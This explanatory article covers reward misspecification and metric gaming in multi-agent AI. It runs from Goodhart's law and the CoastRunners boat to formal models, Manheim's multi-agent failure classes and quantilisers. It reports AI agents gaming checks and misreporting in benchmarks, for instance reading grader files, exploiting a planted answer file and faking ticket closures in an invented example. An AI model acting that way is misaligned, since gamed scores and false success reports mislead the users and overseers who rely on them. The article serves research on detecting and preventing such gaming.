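# Reward misspecification and metric gaming in multi-agent AI systems

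## What it means for a group of agents to game a measure

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as writing and running code, answering customers, searching files or playing a game. Its users often find it difficult or impossible to measure what they want from it, so they measure something related and use that to guide the agent. For example, a company that wants its customers' problems solved might count closed support tickets, and a software team that wants a working program might count passed tests. Metric gaming occurs when an agent raises the count in ways that don't help the customers or improve the program.

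Much of the research concerns one agent and one score, but companies increasingly run agents in groups. Groups add complications because agents divide work, share or compete for credit, and read what the others have written. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) described the failures specific to interacting agents as more complex and less well understood than single-agent failures. He wrote the paper years before anyone used teams of language models, and took his motivating examples from poker programs.

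### The fault and the exploit

The *true objective* is what the people who set the task want, whether or not anyone measures it. The *proxy* is the measured quantity that stands in for it, such as a reward, a test result, a grade or a key performance indicator. The *checker* is the automatic test, grader or reviewer that turns an agent's work into that number.

*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between a proxy and the true objective. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats a reward as misspecified when the proxy fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. This happens, for example, when the people in charge would prefer answer A to answer B but the checker gives B the higher mark. Only the order of the marks matters here, not their size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the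 example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every mark is wrong, but no harm follows because whatever raises the mark also raises the true reward.

None of this requires an agent to have done anything, and neither does a definition that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 and that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates. Under that definition, a true reward and its proxy are *hackable* if one policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. This is a property of the two reward functions, so somebody could check it on paper before running any agent.

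*Metric gaming* means raising the proxy in a way that does not serve the true objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the misspecified task, since the learning algorithm did its job. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects many such anecdotes, reports that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, which is a reason not to blame the designer either.

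Agents can game a measure only if it has a fault, but a measure can be faulty for years without anyone gaming it. For example, a test suite that ignores memory use is misspecified even if every program that passes it happens to use little memory. The distinction matters in practice because fixing a measure and restraining an agent are different tasks.

Two parts of the definition are unsettled. The first is whether the true objective must get worse as the proxy improves. Wang and colleagues reserve the term *reward hacking* for such cases, but Wahi points out that an exploit can also raise the proxy without changing the quality of the work. The wider usage is better for groups of agents, where wasted effort and false reports matter even when nothing measurable deteriorates. The second is how to tell gaming from ingenuity. Krakovna and colleagues compare the Lego arm with Move 37, a move by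 the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts and proved pivotal in the game. Both were unexpected ways to score, and only the designers' intention separates them, so the line can be hard to draw when nobody has written that intention down.

Machine-learning papers mostly call metric gaming "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". Wang and colleagues also list "goal misgeneralisation" as a related term, but it fits less well. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* treats it as a separate body of work, about agents that pursue goals at odds with the ones their training objective encodes. This could happen even with a good proxy.

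### Goodhart's law and the boat race

People gamed measures long before computers did, and the usual shorthand for the problem, Goodhart's law, comes from economics. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, presented a paper on monetary targets at a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia; it reappeared in a later collection as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that one quantity moves with another, start steering the first to control the second, and find that they no longer move together. Goodhart called the claim a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

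The version most people know is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in the glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law*, trace that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was discussing examination results in *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 paper on audit in British universities. Her version concerns people who are judged by the measure, whereas Goodhart's concerns a correlation, which can break without anybody cheating. A law named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, which Manheim and Garrabrant also quote, is closer still to gaming: the more people use an indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Manheim and Garrabrant complain that writers have stretched Goodhart's law until its meaning is perhaps ambiguous. The law is a fair warning, but explaining why a proxy fails,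 or how fast, takes a more formal account.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example in AI, an agent that the company trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the racing and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It scored 20 percent more than human players on average, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

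Krakovna and colleagues later classified this case as badly designed *reward shaping*, the practice of giving small rewards for progress toward a goal. According to OpenAI, nobody had added such rewards, and the mistake was to trust the game's own points. On either account, the fault existed before the agent did. The game scores people in the same way, but OpenAI expected the vast majority of them to try to finish the course because they know what a race is, whereas the agent had only the score to go on.

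The boat example shows that gaming a measure takes little cunning, although the word "gaming" suggests otherwise. Wahi argues more generally that an optimiser need not represent the weakness in its checker, because keeping whatever scores well is enough to concentrate behaviour on that weakness.

### Two ways for a score to reach an agent

OpenAI trained its boat with *reinforcement learning*. In this method, an agent tries actions, a checker scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's *weights*, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The agent does not have to be told that a score exists. For language models, Wang and colleagues distinguish three sources of the reward: a second model that has learned to predict human preferences, an AI judge, and a program such as a unit test. All three discard information.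 For instance, a test that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish a careful derivation from a lucky guess.

An agent can also be given a score to pursue through its instructions. An operator can tell a finished model, without changing its weights, to close forty tickets or get the highest mark it can. A *target*, for an agent, is a level of the proxy that someone tells it to reach, which is narrower than Strathern's use of the word. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) argues that instructing a model this way has the same structure as training it. The prompt is a lossy version of the user's intention, since it omits requirements that seemed too obvious to state and alternatives the user had already rejected. The agent works from the prompt, so satisfying it to the letter while violating the intention is metric gaming, with the prompt as proxy.

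Models that have finished training readily game measures. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current AI agents tasks that called for honest work and planted an opportunity to cheat in each. In one, an agent had to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken and finish the round with the highest possible score, but a stray file contained the coordinates. Across ten categories of task, the overall cheating score ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. These figures count attempts to exploit planted opportunities, so they don't estimate how often the same agents cheat in ordinary work, but they do show that gaming persists in current systems. The researchers also had to rely on context to define cheating. Looking up an existing proof may be sensible when a user simply wants the proof, but it is cheating when the task is to assess whether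 the agent can find one alone.

Some cases fall between the two routes. Without changing a model's weights, an operator can draw many answers and keep the one the checker scores highest, or keep rewriting the model's standing instructions until the scores improve. Wahi reports that one prompt revision in a production system for identifying defects raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt had adopted the vocabulary that the judge scored most highly. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

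In practice, an agent has usually been shaped by reinforcement learning before someone gives it a target. If it games that target, observers cannot tell from the outcome alone how much of the behavior came from a habit acquired in training and how much from the instruction. The difference matters more in a group. If ten agents are copies of one model, they all share the habits it acquired in training, but an operator can give each copy a different target and change it quickly.

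### Forms of group

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of methods for training teams of language models, puts the form of the team before the choice of algorithm, arguing that the form determines what anyone can reward and where they can assign credit. The review lists six forms, but a coarser division is enough for metric gaming, and real systems often combine its categories.

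Agents may train together, with each agent's weights changing while the others' change too. Each agent therefore learns in an environment that includes the others' current behaviour, good or bad. The designers must decide whether to reward each agent for its own results or all of them for their joint result.

*From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes a **planner with workers**, in which a central agent interprets the task, divides it among specialised workers and combines their results. This adds a layer of proxies, because the planner may judge a worker by its report and the user then judges the planner by the combined result. The planner can sincerely repeat a worker's false claim of success in its summary.

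**Peers with a shared record** have no such centre. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a security survey, describes "blackboard" systems in which agents work at different times and communicate by reading from and writing to a common store. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes a shared arrangement in which all agents use one central memory, including a procedural part that records how to do things. When one agent discovers a useful method or a shortcut, it becomes available to all of them.

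**Competitors in a market** may have different owners and aims. When agents set prices or bid for work on behalf of different firms, each is judged by its own firm's measure, and one agent's gain may be another's loss. An agent that inflates its results changes what its rivals must do to keep up.

A group can game a measure without a shared plan. Each member may game it separately, one may game it while the rest pass the result along, or members may copy the behavior from each other.

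### A support desk

A small invented example makes these possibilities easier to compare. Several AI agents staff a support desk. Each has 10 units of effort a day and divides them between closing tickets and fixing the underlying causes that make customers write in. Call the first amount *m* and the second *u*. One unit spent on tickets closes one ticket, and the company counts closed tickets. It does not measure the fixing of causes. The true value of an agent's day is

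$$V = 2\sqrt{m \cdot u}$$

The two amounts are multiplied because each is worth little without the other. The same faults will come back tomorrow if an agent only closes tickets, and today's customers are left waiting if it only fixes causes. The value is highest, at 10, with an even split of *m* = *u* = 5, and is zero at *m* = 10.

An agent can also dishonestly mark a ticket as closed without solving anything. Such a sham closure takes half a unit of effort, counts as a closed ticket and adds nothing to *V*. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a paper on reducing reward hacking by intervening in a model's internal representations, includes nearly the same case among its illustrative sentences. In that example, the metric rewards closures, so the model closes tickets without fixing the issues and lets them return as new tickets.

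| How the agent spends its 10 units | *m* | *u* | Sham closures | Tickets counted | True value *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Mostly tickets | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Even split plus shams | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Tickets only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Shams only | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

When an honest agent spends all its effort and closes no more than five tickets, the count is a good guide because more tickets mean more value. Beyond five, each additional ticket reduces value, by about 0.2 for the sixth and 6 for the tenth. The two rows with eight tickets look identical to a manager who sees only the count, and they happen to be equally valuable, though one involves no deceit. Both are metric gaming in the sense above, since both raise the count while reducing the value the company wants. Both are possible because of the same fault in the count, which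 omits *u* and does not distinguish real closures from sham ones.

How the agents respond to that fault depends on three things the formula doesn't specify: how high the target is, whether the company counts tickets for each agent or for the whole desk, and what the agents can see of each other. An agent can meet a target of five tickets on its best possible day, but no honest agent can meet a target of twelve, because ten units of effort produce at most ten real closures. If the desk gets a single total, an agent that fixes causes all day and an agent that does nothing would receive the same score. If the agents share a record of closed tickets, they can see each other's sham closures and the credit those closures earned.

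## Why optimising a proxy fails, and what a second agent adds

In the support-desk example, the ticket count was a good guide up to five tickets and a bad one after that. Many proxies follow this pattern, where mild optimisation helps and strong optimisation does damage. Most of the theory that explains the pattern concerns a single agent, but groups of agents have the same problem as well as others of their own.

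### Why true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turn with geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. This list of frequencies is the policy's *occupancy measure*, η, and it marks a point in a space that has one dimension for every pairing of a situation with an action. An agent cannot reach every point, because the environment limits which situations follow from which actions. The reachable points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The expected reward of a policy π is then

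$$J_R(\pi) = \eta^{\pi} \cdot R$$

which multiplies each frequency by the reward for that action and adds up the results. Because this sum is linear, a reward function amounts to a direction in the space. Optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction without leaving the solid.

The proxy and the true reward are two such directions. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees and the agent starts inside the solid, its first moves toward higher proxy reward also raise the true reward. Eventually the agent reaches a face. It cannot pass through, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

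A simplified support desk has the same geometry. Suppose each closed ticket is worth 1 and each unit of effort spent on underlying causes is worth 2. The true value is then *m* + 2*u*, where *m* is the number of closed tickets and *u* is the effort spent on underlying causes, while the proxy is still *m*. An untrained agent with 10 units of effort spends 2 on closing tickets and 2 on underlying causes, and wastes the other 6.

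| Stage | *m* | *u* | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| The agent runs out of spare effort | 8 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| The proxy reaches its maximum | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

On the first leg the agent uses up its wasted effort without lowering the true value. On the second it can close more tickets only by fixing fewer causes. The angle between the proxy and true rewards is about 63 degrees. If fixing a cause were worth half as much as closing a ticket, the angle would be about 27 degrees and the second leg would raise the true value too. This explains why a bad proxy sometimes does no harm. More optimisation is riskier because each new face turns the agent further from its original direction.

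Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The designer supplies θ, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy *R*₁ and the unknown true reward. Training stops at the first policy for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M_\tau R_1 \rVert$$

The left side is the proxy reward the agent would gain per unit of distance on its next step. On the right, *M*<sub>τ</sub> removes any part of the reward that no policy can affect. On the simplified desk, the proxy reward rises by 1 per unit of distance on the first leg and by about 0.71 on the second. With θ at 63 degrees, the right side is about 0.89, so the agent stops after the first leg, at a true value of 12.

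The rule guarantees that the true reward will not rise and then fall, provided θ is an upper limit. It does not guarantee a good result. An agent that spent all its effort on causes would produce a value of 20. The rule is also pessimistic, because it stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle would start to fall. If θ is too small, the agent may do as badly as with no rule.

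To see how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised, Karwowski and colleagues sampled small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states. For each they drew a true reward and ten proxies, ranging from the true reward toward an unrelated one. The rise and fall occurred in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so it generalises less well than the geometric explanation and is weak evidence of how often the same fall will occur when a language model is optimised for a company's metric.

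### When the measure leaves something out

Many real proxies omit parts of the true objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values all *L* attributes of the world, but the reward covers only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. A constraint represents limited resources. Once the agent reaches it, raising one attribute means lowering another.

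Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

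Suppose, for example, that the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the agent shifts resources evenly toward revenue and engagement, it reaches 5 for each attribute, a total of 20 and the best possible. The proxy can still rise, so the agent keeps going. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the others. The proxy has risen from 2 to 14.1, while the true total has fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

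Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level. First, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The second condition fails in the example with a floor at zero, where the damage stops at 14.1. When both conditions hold, changing the optimisation algorithm or the choice of *J* attributes does not avoid the loss.

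According to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), reviewers were mostly positive but questioned how far the results apply to current real-world settings. The doubt is reasonable because the theorem describes an agent that optimises one proxy forever, whereas companies revise their metrics and switch systems off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining by repeatedly updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most, provided the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough. They also show that an agent avoids the harm described in the theorem if it keeps constant the attributes that the proxy omits, but they concede that this is difficult when nobody has listed those attributes.

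A proxy can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a small reward for something useful only as a step toward the goal. In its main example, reaching the real goal gives a large reward *M* but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. Staying at the intermediate step earns an average of *M*/20, which is more over time, so the agent never leaves. The boat that circled its lagoon failed in a similar way, by pursuing targets that were supposed to accompany a race.

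### From employees to AI agents

Economists had already studied incomplete measures in workplaces. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee who divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In its simplest form, with the support desk's letters, the employee chooses *m* and *u* to maximise

$$s + b\,m - c(m+u)$$

where *s* is a salary, *b* is a bonus for each closed ticket and *c* is the personal cost of the total effort. A unit of effort costs the employee the same on either task, but only tickets pay. Any bonus above zero therefore moves all the effort to tickets, and on the original desk the true value falls to zero. With no bonus, the employee has no reason to prefer one task and may as well split the effort as the employer asks. This works only if people will do some work without a bonus, which the model assumes. The full version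 adds noisy measurement and an employee who dislikes risky pay.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recounts Holmström and Milgrom's example of teacher pay. A bonus for test scores would encourage test preparation at the expense of creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. The paper applies the lesson to self-driving cars. Designers can easily reward speed but not consideration for other drivers, so they may have to reward speed less than they could.

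Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the analogy into a formal mapping. The designer takes the employer's place, the AI agent the employee's, and the evaluation system replaces the pay scheme. The tasks become *N* aspects of quality, of which the evaluation covers *K*, and the agent divides a fixed budget of effort among them. It behaves as though it valued aspect *i* with the weight

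$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here *w*<sub>i</sub> is the designer's true weight on the aspect, *r*<sub>i</sub> is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real objective, drives behaviour. Effort has diminishing returns. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured aspect than the designer would want, and generally less.

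In the support desk example, suppose tickets and causes each have a true weight of 1, the evaluation gives tickets a weight of 1 and causes a weight of 0, quality is the square root of effort, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1 for tickets and 0.5 for causes, and its best split of ten units is 8 and 2, which is the "mostly tickets" row of the earlier table. At λ = 0 the split would be even, and as λ approaches 1 nearly all the effort goes to tickets.

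Wang and Huang call the ratio of the agent's weight to the designer's the *distortion index*. They propose computing it before deployment, because a designer can examine how a reward model responds to each aspect of quality more directly than an employer can usually examine a pay scheme's effects. The designer still has to estimate λ and the true weights.

Wang and Huang's second result is that if pairs of tools can interact, the number of interactions that could go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Ten tools have 45 pairs, and twenty have 190. An evaluation budget that grows more slowly will cover a shrinking share of these interactions. They conclude that distortion must grow too, but the proposition they cite establishes only that some distortion exists whenever evaluation is incomplete. The uncovered interactions might matter very little, and the paper is purely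 theoretical, with no experiments to test whether they do.

Several assumptions about employees also apply to AI agents. An agent has limited computation, its evaluators miss things, and training makes its behaviour respond to the evaluation. Employees' dislike of effort does not carry over. Wang and Huang's agent has no taste for leisure and always uses its whole budget. If the evaluation gave every aspect a weight close to zero, the agent's weights would therefore be almost proportional to the designer's, and it would behave almost perfectly. Taken literally, the model implies that the designer should hardly evaluate the agent at all. But the model has no term for learning, and AI developers tolerate some distortion because training on a reward makes agents competent, much as employers tolerate it because a bonus increases effort.

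Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that employees bring their own interests to the job, whereas an AI agent's goal comes from its designer. With an AI agent, a conflict of interest arises only when the reward the designer wrote differs from what the designer wanted.

### Two models with the same origin

If optimising a faulty reward causes gaming, agents trained with more reinforcement learning should game more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and the initial training on text. After that training, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates example answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning.

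Both worked alone in a sealed environment on four kinds of task: processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. Each task had an honest solution as well as shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or reading a file meant for the grader. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. The logs of each run were then searched for exploits using fixed rules, and a manual check of 50 flagged runs agreed with the rules in 94% of cases.

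V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families, but the rates for individual families are less reliable. Thaman reports ten instances of each six-step family per model, or sixty scored steps. A single exploit would therefore give a rate of 1.7%, yet V3's rates by family run from 0.4% to 0.8%. They may be weighted averages, but the overall gap is safer to rely on.

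Thaman treats the comparison as strong evidence of an association, not as a clean test of reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in everything that followed their initial training. R1-Zero also had no supervised stage, in which a model can learn ordinary norms of conduct, and this may explain part of the gap. Among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also had higher rates. None of the thirteen models dates from 2026.

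Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, which had the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all thirteen models, to 3.9% for V3 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. Models don't get tired, but they have time limits and they fail at hard tasks, and either could make a shortcut more attractive, much as effort does for people.

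### What a second agent changes

All of these accounts treat the rest of the world as fixed. In the geometric account, the environment determines both the shape of the polytope and the angle between the rewards. Other agents are part of that environment, so when they change their behaviour, the faces move and a stopping point that was safe may no longer be safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's cautious agent has a similar weakness, because another agent can deplete an omitted attribute that the cautious agent leaves alone.

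Manheim sorts the additional failures into five classes. In each, an agent that could have done well makes its own outcome worse because of what others do, whether or not anyone means harm.

In *accidental steering*, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. Manheim's example is two pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. If each program sets its price at a fixed multiple of the other's, and the product of the two multiples is greater than one, the price rises every round without limit. Either program would have been harmless if the other seller had kept its price steady.

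A *coordination failure* is a clash between agents whose goals are compatible. Manheim describes researchers who compete for grants from a fixed pool. All of them want science to advance, but writing applications takes time away from their research. In his model, agents bid for a resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. Two agents with ten units each will get half the resource whether both bid one unit or both bid eight, but if they bid eight, each has only two units left for using its share.

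*Adversarial misalignment* requires an opponent who works out how another agent makes choices and steers it toward its mistakes. For example, some electricity markets set prices with a known optimisation procedure, and the owner of a power plant can schedule maintenance so that the procedure sets prices in the owner's favour. Manheim says the energy company Enron did this legally. The owner can exploit the procedure because it works exactly as its designers intended and is therefore predictable.

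*Input spoofing* corrupts the evidence an agent learns from. Sellers can post false reviews to mislead a rating system, or discourage dissatisfied customers from reviewing at all. Manheim calls the second tactic filtering, and it may be harder to detect because every remaining review is genuine.

In *goal co-option*, the opponent controls something the victim relies on and directly changes the victim's reward, output or stored data. For example, an attacker who alters a limited number of labels in the training data can severely reduce a classifier's accuracy.

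The evidence for these classes is uneven. Manheim ran no experiments. For input spoofing and goal co-option, he could cite research on attacks against learning systems, including the altered labels. Those attacks show that the weaknesses exist, but the attackers were researchers, not AI agents trying to raise their own scores. The evidence for accidental steering and adversarial misalignment came from real incidents in markets where nobody controlled the conditions. The evidence for coordination failure came from economics and a toy model. All five classes were therefore still conceptual as predictions about score-driven AI agents when he proposed them. Neither Thaman's benchmark nor Wang and Huang's theory changes that, since Thaman tested agents one at a time and Wang and Huang leave groups to future work.

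### Whether well-aligned agents can fail together

Manheim claims that such failures can occur even when the agents' goals agree. In his threshold model, each agent raises its own variable, and the group benefits from the total until it passes a limit, after which the whole amount counts as harm. Suppose the limit is 10 and each of three agents adds 4. One agent produces a benefit of 4 and two produce 8, but three produce a harm of 12. Each agent would pass a test in which it worked alone, because it cannot reach the limit by itself, and below the limit a higher score always means a better result.

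A score that ignores the total is misspecified for the group, so these agents were never well aligned. An agent that pursued the real goal and could see the total would stop at ten. The same is true of the bidding example, where agents that knew they shared a goal would bid very little. Manheim's claim therefore holds only in a narrower form, that good goals are not sufficient because each agent also needs an accurate picture of what the others are doing. He traces all five classes to agents whose models of the world do not fully account for other agents.

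For the classes that involve an opponent, the answer depends on whom the agents are aligned with. An agent that faithfully serves one firm can still deceive an agent that faithfully serves a rival. Agents that all pursue the same owner's true objective have no motive to deceive each other. A faulty per-agent score can create a motive, for instance when a worker agent gains by misleading the planner that grades it.

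Manheim also considers limiting how hard each agent optimises, for example by having it accept any result above a threshold. He expects this to reduce accidental over-optimisation, but not to protect an agent from an opponent or prevent failures that arise from interaction. The three agents could still fail through interaction if each had a modest target of 4, met it exactly and stopped, because the total would still be 12.

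## Reaching a threshold versus maximising a score

Manheim's three agents, which each reached 4 and stopped, were *satisficing*. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the word in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). He imagined a simple creature that needs only food, which is scattered in heaps. The creature wanders until it sees a heap, then eats and rests. It can survive without comparing heaps or working out the best route, as long as heaps are common enough. Simon thought people and animals usually lack the information and computing power to find the best option, and can often manage without finding it.

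AI researchers took up the idea for a different reason. Their agents may have plenty of computing power, and the researchers worry about what those agents will find when they search for the best option under a faulty measure. If mild optimisation helps and strong optimisation does damage, an agent that stops at a good-enough score might avoid the damage.

### Three decision rules

Let *S*(*a*) be the proxy's score for an action *a*. A maximiser needs only this score, and a satisficer also needs a threshold *T*. A quantiliser also needs the score, along with a fraction *q* and a trusted distribution γ, which gives each action a probability, such as how often experienced staff take it.

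| Rule | Inputs | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | *S* | The action with the highest *S*(*a*) |
| Satisficer | *S*, *T* | Any action with *S*(*a*) ≥ *T* |
| Quantiliser | *S*, γ, *q* | A random draw from γ, limited to its best-scoring fraction *q* |

The satisficer's rule is incomplete because many actions may reach the threshold, and the rule doesn't specify which to take. Simon's creature takes the first heap it sees, while other versions of the satisficer pick at random. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addressed this with the quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a formalisation of satisficing. Among high-scoring actions, a quantiliser favours those already common in the base distribution γ.

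### Targets at the support desk

The table shows what happens on the support desk under different instructions. As before, the true value is 2√(*m*·*u*) and a sham closure takes half a unit of effort.

| Instruction and response | *m* | *u* | Shams | Count | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise honestly | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Target 6, spare effort on causes | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 9.8 |
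| Target 6, spare effort left idle | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Target 9, no shams | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Target 9, some shams | 6 | 2.5 | 3 | 9 | 7.7 |
| Target 12, fewest possible shams | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Target 12, more shams | 4 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 5.7 |

With a target of 6, the agent has no reason to close a seventh ticket, so it has four units to spare. The target does not specify how to use them. If the agent works on causes, the desk gets nearly the best possible value, and if it stops work, the desk gets nothing. The benefit of the threshold therefore depends on something else, such as a second instruction or a habit from training.

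The threshold also does not distinguish real closures from shams. An agent with ten units of effort can reach a count of six or more with 100 different combinations of real and sham closures, only five of which contain no shams. An agent that picked uniformly among the 100 would cheat 95% of the time, even with no preference for cheating. A maximiser on the same desk would close 20 shams, so the satisficer usually cheats less, but it has no more reason to be honest.

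A high target can give an agent a reason to cheat even when it cares about the true value. If the agent must report nine closures, it achieves more of that value with three sham closures than with none, because the shams free time for fixing causes. In this example, for an agent that just meets its target, the first few shams raise the value when the target is above about 6.7, and every sham lowers it when the target is below that. The formula leaves out the harm of misleading customers and managers, so it overstates the value of sham closures.

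The impossible target of 12 requires at least four shams, and even an agent that uses only four has no time left for causes. An agent that ignored the target and split its effort evenly would produce the full value of 10.

### When an agent has to learn its options

The desk agents know what each activity yields, but real agents often have to find out. The simplest model of this is the *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly tries several options whose average payoffs are unknown. In a *satisficing bandit*, the learner looks for any option whose average payoff is above a threshold.

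Aiming for a threshold instead of the highest score can save a great deal of effort. Suppose one way of handling tickets succeeds 70% of the time and another 71%. A maximiser needs roughly 17,000 tries of each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. A satisficer with a threshold of 50% needs only about 21 tries to conclude that the first method is good enough.

Early stopping also changes what the agent discovers. A maximiser keeps testing alternatives and will eventually try a sham closure if that is among its options. What a satisficer learns to do depends heavily on which options it tries early. It may never learn that shams work if it happens to try an honest method first, but it may also find the sham first and stop there.

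### The quantiliser's guarantee

A quantiliser limits harm through a simple fact about probabilities. It discards all but the best-scoring fraction *q* of γ and scales up what remains so that the probabilities add to one. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. If *Q*(*a*) is the quantiliser's probability of taking action *a*, and *c*(*a*) is the harm that the action does beyond what the score captures, then

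$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

provided that *c*(*a*) is never negative. With *q* = 0.1, expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution. With *q* = 0.01, it is at most 100 times.

For example, suppose the support desk has records of 1,000 working days by human staff, one of which involved sham closures. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 ranks the days by tickets closed, keeps the top 100 and imitates one of them at random. If the dishonest day is in the top 100, the agent copies it with probability 1%, which is ten times its original frequency. If it ranks lower, the agent never copies it. A maximiser would always copy the day with the most tickets closed, which may well be the dishonest one.

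The bound holds however badly the designers chose the score. The score determines which actions the agent keeps, but it cannot multiply any action's probability by more than 1/*q*. *When to use quantilization*, a post that restates Taylor's theorems, adds that no other strategy with the same cap on probabilities achieves a higher expected score. It also explains why a milder form of maximising, which adjusts the score for how common each action is, doesn't give the same protection. The agent would still tend to settle on one fixed action, and all the hidden harm might lie in that action.

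An easy way to approximate this is to draw *N* answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the *N* draws, so its probability of being chosen is at most *N* times its probability in a single draw. Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most *N*, much as with *q* = 1/*N*.

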